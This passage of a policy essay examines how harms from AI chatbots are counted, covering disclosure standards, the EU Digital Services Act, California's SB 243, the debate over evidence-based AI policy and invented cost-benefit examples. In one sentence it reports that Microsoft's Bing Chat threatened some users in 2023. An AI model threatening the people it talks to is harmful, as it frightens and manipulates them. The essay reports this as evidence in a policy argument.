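| 10% of adults have been targets of AI voice scams | An explicit statement of whether respondents signed themselves up | AAPOR |
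| At least 1.2 million children in 11 countries are victims of sexual deepfakes | An estimate of the error, including bias where possible | UK code |
| 485,000 AI-related tipline reports in six months | Any change in reporting that could have raised the count | STROBE EPIC |

A publisher can follow all these rules and still produce a bad number. Von Elm and colleagues stress that STROBE doesn't measure the quality of a study, and they took some of their examples of good reporting from studies that later research failed to confirm. Even if McAfee had disclosed every detail of its voice-scam survey, its respondents still wouldn't have known whether the voice on the phone was a clone.

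General disclosure rules can also miss what matters most for a rare harm. AAPOR requires disclosure of how many interviews a subgroup result is based on, but not how many people said yes. Under that rule, UNICEF wouldn't need to disclose that its estimate of deepfake victims in Pakistan is based on 12 children who said yes.

### What the law makes companies count

Unlike these codes, Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act can force a company to hand over its data. Researchers apply to a national regulator, disclose their funding, and show that they are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. If the regulator approves, it requires the company to provide data for research into "systemic risks", which include risks to minors and serious harm to mental wellbeing. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. A company can ask for a change to the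 request if it doesn't have the data or if sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets.

Article 40 covers some chatbots but wasn't designed for them. It applies only to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. Researchers can therefore ask for data on a chatbot built into a designated platform, such as Grok on X.

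Article 40 is harder to apply to a stand-alone chatbot. ChatGPT isn't a social network, but its web search could qualify it as a search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of that function for the six months to September 2025, well over the threshold. But the Commission must also designate the service, and the duties begin only four months after it does. A designation limited to search might also leave out conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web, probably including many about loneliness or suicide. A companion app with two million European users would be too small for Article 40 to cover, however risky its conversations were.

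Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers access to data but doesn't make companies publish any particular count. Other parts of the act require platforms to report regularly on content moderation, including indicators of how accurate their automated tools are and how often those tools may be wrong. It is therefore reasonable to ask OpenAI for the error rates behind its mental health estimates.

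California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, requires operators to count crisis referrals. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. From July 2027, they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many such referrals they issued in the previous calendar year, starting with 2026. The office must publish the data.

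This count will have no denominator, because the law doesn't require companies to report how many users they have or how many different people received a referral. Suppose two companies each have 1,500 users in crisis in a year. One detects 80% of them and shows each a hotline number once, which makes 1,200 referrals. The other shows the number after any message that contains the word "suicide", including homework questions about *Romeo and Juliet*, and makes 60,000 referrals. The second company would report 50 times as many referrals as the first, though both had the same number of users in crisis, and a company that detected none of its users in crisis would report zero.

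SB 243 requires companies to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, but it sets no maximum error rate and requires no outside audit. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), a paper on laws that make AI companies describe their training data, calls this kind of weakness an "enforcement gap", where a law requires a disclosure but provides no way to ensure that it is accurate. It also describes an "outcome gap" between complying with such a law and changing the behaviour that causes harm. For example, a company could report its referrals accurately every year without improving what its chatbot tells people in crisis.

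Usage transparency reports would cover more than one number. Balayn and colleagues describe a proposal by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI companies publish regular reports, as social media platforms do, to fill a "data vacuum" about harms and misuse. Other researchers have made a template for such reports, and a proposed American law would have the Federal Trade Commission set disclosure standards.

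A useful report on harms would document suicide, psychosis and emotional reliance as fully as OpenAI's Signals series documents ordinary topics. It would have to count both people and messages, and state how often its classifier is wrong.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Researchers disagree about how much evidence a government should have before it acts. In 2024, 17 of them argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". California Governor Gavin Newsom gave a similar reason that year for vetoing SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI.

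Supporters of this view want governments to concentrate on marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond that of older technology such as search engines, which is close to the idea of attributable harm. By this test, the number of teenagers who discuss suicide with a chatbot is of little use until we know what they would have found on the web or done alone without one. Supporters also point out that governments that act too early may adopt unnecessary or ineffective measures.

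The argument against making governments wait for evidence is that companies control much of it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. The paper also quotes legal advice that warns companies against writing down the dangers of their products, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. A company therefore has a reason not to study whether its chatbot harms teenagers, since the results may be used against it, and without a study it can truthfully say it has no evidence of harm.

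Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation, and that demanding strong evidence leads policymakers to neglect harms that are hard to measure. A teenager's slow withdrawal from friends would be one such harm. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, also noted that many people calling for evidence-based policy doubted catastrophic risks and opposed SB 1047.

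Casper and colleagues' solution separates substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it, for example by requiring them to document and report things. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason, though not always a decisive one, to postpone substantive rules. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, since these produce the missing evidence.

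They list 15 such measures, including independent risk assessments, incident reports and regular reports on how people use AI systems after release. By their count in February 2025, the EU was the only one of the seven jurisdictions they compared that required the usage reports. The other six were Brazil, Canada, China, South Korea, the UK and the US.

Casper and colleagues also accuse the 2024 article of hiding conflicts of interest, because five of its 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta, had ties to companies that it didn't name. The article later added a general note that some authors had other affiliations, and several have since listed their company ties in print. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't refute the article's argument.

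A better reply to Casper and colleagues is that supporters of evidence-based policy want governments to help produce evidence rather than wait for it. They too cite tobacco and fossil fuels as cases in which industry abused the demand for evidence. They want governments to make companies disclose more to the public, monitor harms after release, and protect independent researchers from legal action. The 2024 article was less specific, and Casper and colleagues call its milestones "unworkably vague", but the two sides now largely agree on collecting data.

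Process rules also impose burdens. Casper and colleagues argue that these are much lighter than a ban's, and that leading companies have already promised to do many of the same things. They consider the danger of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" compared with the risks of AI. That is plausible for their example, registering the largest models, but less so for chat logs. A law that made companies store and classify children's conversations about suicide could expose very private data, and a child who knew about it might stop asking for help. A badly designed form can also mislead people, as the tipline's single "Generative AI" checkbox did for six months. These problems are good reasons to design reporting rules carefully, but they don't justify having none.

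Most of the remaining disagreement is about bans and other burdensome rules. How precise a prevalence figure has to be for such a rule depends on how burdensome the rule is, how many cases it prevents and how bad each case is, so neither side's general principle settles the question.

### When a tenfold error changes the decision

Here is an invented example. A country with 20 million teenagers is considering a rule on chatbots that would cost $100 million a year. One survey finds that 5% of teenagers suffer a certain harm each year, and another finds 0.5%. AI causes 2% of the cases, and the rule would prevent half of those.

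cases averted = teenagers × prevalence × share attributable to AI × share prevented

The higher figure gives 20,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 10,000 cases a year, at $10,000 each. The lower figure gives 1,000 cases a year, at $100,000 each.

Correcting the tenfold error with a better survey could change the decision only if the government values preventing a case at between $10,000 and $100,000. If a case is an unpleasant conversation worth $500 to prevent, the rule is too expensive even at a prevalence of 5%. If a case is a serious illness worth $1 million to prevent, the rule is worthwhile even at 0.5%.

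An error in the share attributable to AI matters just as much as an error in prevalence:

| Prevalence | Share attributable to AI | Cases averted per year | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 10,000 | $10,000 |
| 0.5% | 2% | 1,000 | $100,000 |
| 5% | 0.2% | 1,000 | $100,000 |
| 0.5% | 0.2% | 100 | $1 million |

The share of cases attributable to AI is usually less certain than the prevalence. A government with money for only one study should therefore often compare users with similar non-users rather than run another prevalence survey.

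Severe harms can justify action on very weak prevalence data. In cost-benefit analyses, US government agencies value preventing a death at more than $10 million. At that value, the rule in the example would be worth its cost if it saved ten lives a year, or one for every two million teenagers. No survey could measure a rate that low. Chat logs and medical records from individual deaths would be much more useful, because they can show what the chatbot did and whether the rule would have stopped it. A low prevalence figure isn't a good argument against such a rule, but the rule's supporters still have to show that it would save ten lives a year.

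A ban is different because it also affects people whom the chatbot doesn't harm. Suppose the $100 million rule is a ban, and 12% of the 20 million teenagers, or 2.4 million, get emotional support from the banned products. If losing that support caused the same kind of harm to one in 1,000 of them, the ban would cause 2,400 cases a year. It would still prevent 7,600 more cases than it caused if the prevalence were 5%, but at 0.5% it would cause 1,400 more than it prevented.

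In that situation, the value the government places on a case no longer helps. Even if each case were a death, the government would need to know which prevalence figure was right before it could tell whether the ban saved lives. Bans that affect many people whose use is harmless therefore need better data than, for example, a duty to show a hotline number. Usage figures matter too, because a ban would restrict 6.6 million teenagers if 33% of the 20 million use companions, and 14.4 million if 72% do. Campaigners quote the higher figure as a reason for a ban, but it also means more people would lose something they use.

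We can also estimate the cost of waiting for better evidence, using the original rule without the loss of support and assuming that preventing a case is worth $30,000. If the prevalence is 5%, the rule prevents harm worth $300 million a year, for a net gain of $200 million. If it is 0.5%, the rule prevents harm worth $30 million a year, for a net loss of $70 million. If both are equally likely, the expected net gain from adopting the rule now is $65 million a year.

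If a study revealed the true prevalence, the government would adopt the rule only if the figure was 5%, and the average gain would rise to $100 million a year. Knowing the prevalence is therefore worth $35 million a year, far more than a good survey costs. But postponing the rule for a year to do the study would forgo that year's average gain of $65 million, which almost two years of better decisions would be needed to recover.

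Better still, the government could adopt the rule at once, run the study in the first year, and repeal the rule if the lower figure proves right. This would avoid the delay that Casper and colleagues fear and still give their opponents the evidence they want. It works only if repeal is easy and undoes any damage the rule has done. Even a temporary ban could put a small company out of business for good, or move teenagers to foreign services they keep using after the ban ends.

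### What to ask for

The requirements below become stricter as a rule becomes more costly or harder to reverse. Anyone who quotes a prevalence figure in a hearing, a press release or a news story should be able to state:

- which people it covers, including their ages, and when the data are from
- what counted as a case, in the words that respondents saw or the instructions that the classifier used
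- the period, and whether the percentage is a share of people, users, days, conversations or messages
- how many people or messages were in the sample, and how many of them were cases
- how the researchers found the respondents, or which accounts the company left out
- who paid
- how large the error could be, including false positives if the harm is rare

Much of this fits into one sentence, such as "In a spring 2025 survey for Common Sense Media, 72% of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 said they had used an AI companion at least once, counting ChatGPT if they used it as one." The rest can go in a methods note, as AAPOR allows.

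For a cheap rule that is easy to repeal, such as a duty to refer people in crisis to a hotline, this information and some well-documented cases should usually be enough. A costly rule, or one that restricts many people who come to no harm, needs four more things:

- Independent replication. A different organisation should ask the same questions of a different probability sample, and commit to publishing the answers before it knows them.
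- A second method. If a survey and device logs measure the same behaviour in the same age group and differ tenfold, at least one of them is badly wrong. They needn't agree exactly, as long as both figures lead to the same decision.
- A validated classifier. People should check random samples of both the conversations it flagged and the much larger number it didn't, taken from the service that the figure describes.
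- A comparison group. Researchers should follow similar people who don't use the product, or who use a version with different safeguards, to estimate how much of the harm AI causes.

A government shouldn't wait for a second survey of a severe harm if preventing a few deaths would be enough to justify a rule, but it still needs evidence that the rule would prevent more deaths than it caused.

A legislature has several ways to get this evidence. Some of them don't require a new law:

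- It can fund questions on surveys that the government already runs. In the United States, the Youth Risk Behavior Survey asks high school students to fill in anonymous questionnaires in class, where no parent is looking over their shoulder. Half the students could see one definition of a companion and half another, and some unrelated questions with very rare answers would help identify jokers.
- It can ask regulators to use their existing powers. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they measure and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. A follow-up could ask for error rates and for the number of different people flagged in a year.
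- It can improve the counts that companies must already make. A better version of SB 243 would require the number of users, the number of different people referred to a crisis service, and both figures by age group. As Pfefferkorn recommends for the tipline, the form should have separate fields for separate things. An outside auditor should check a sample of the conversations.
- It can give approved researchers access to chat logs in a secure facility, as Article 40 does for platform data, and extend this to smaller services with many young users. The researchers would also need legal protection if they test a chatbot in ways that break its terms of service.
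- It can introduce a rule in stages. If companies had to show reminders to take a break to a random half of their users for the first six months, researchers could compare the two halves. This would be wrong for a safeguard already known to save lives, but it is reasonable when nobody knows whether the safeguard works.
- It can give the rule an expiry date, with money set aside for a study that must report before then.
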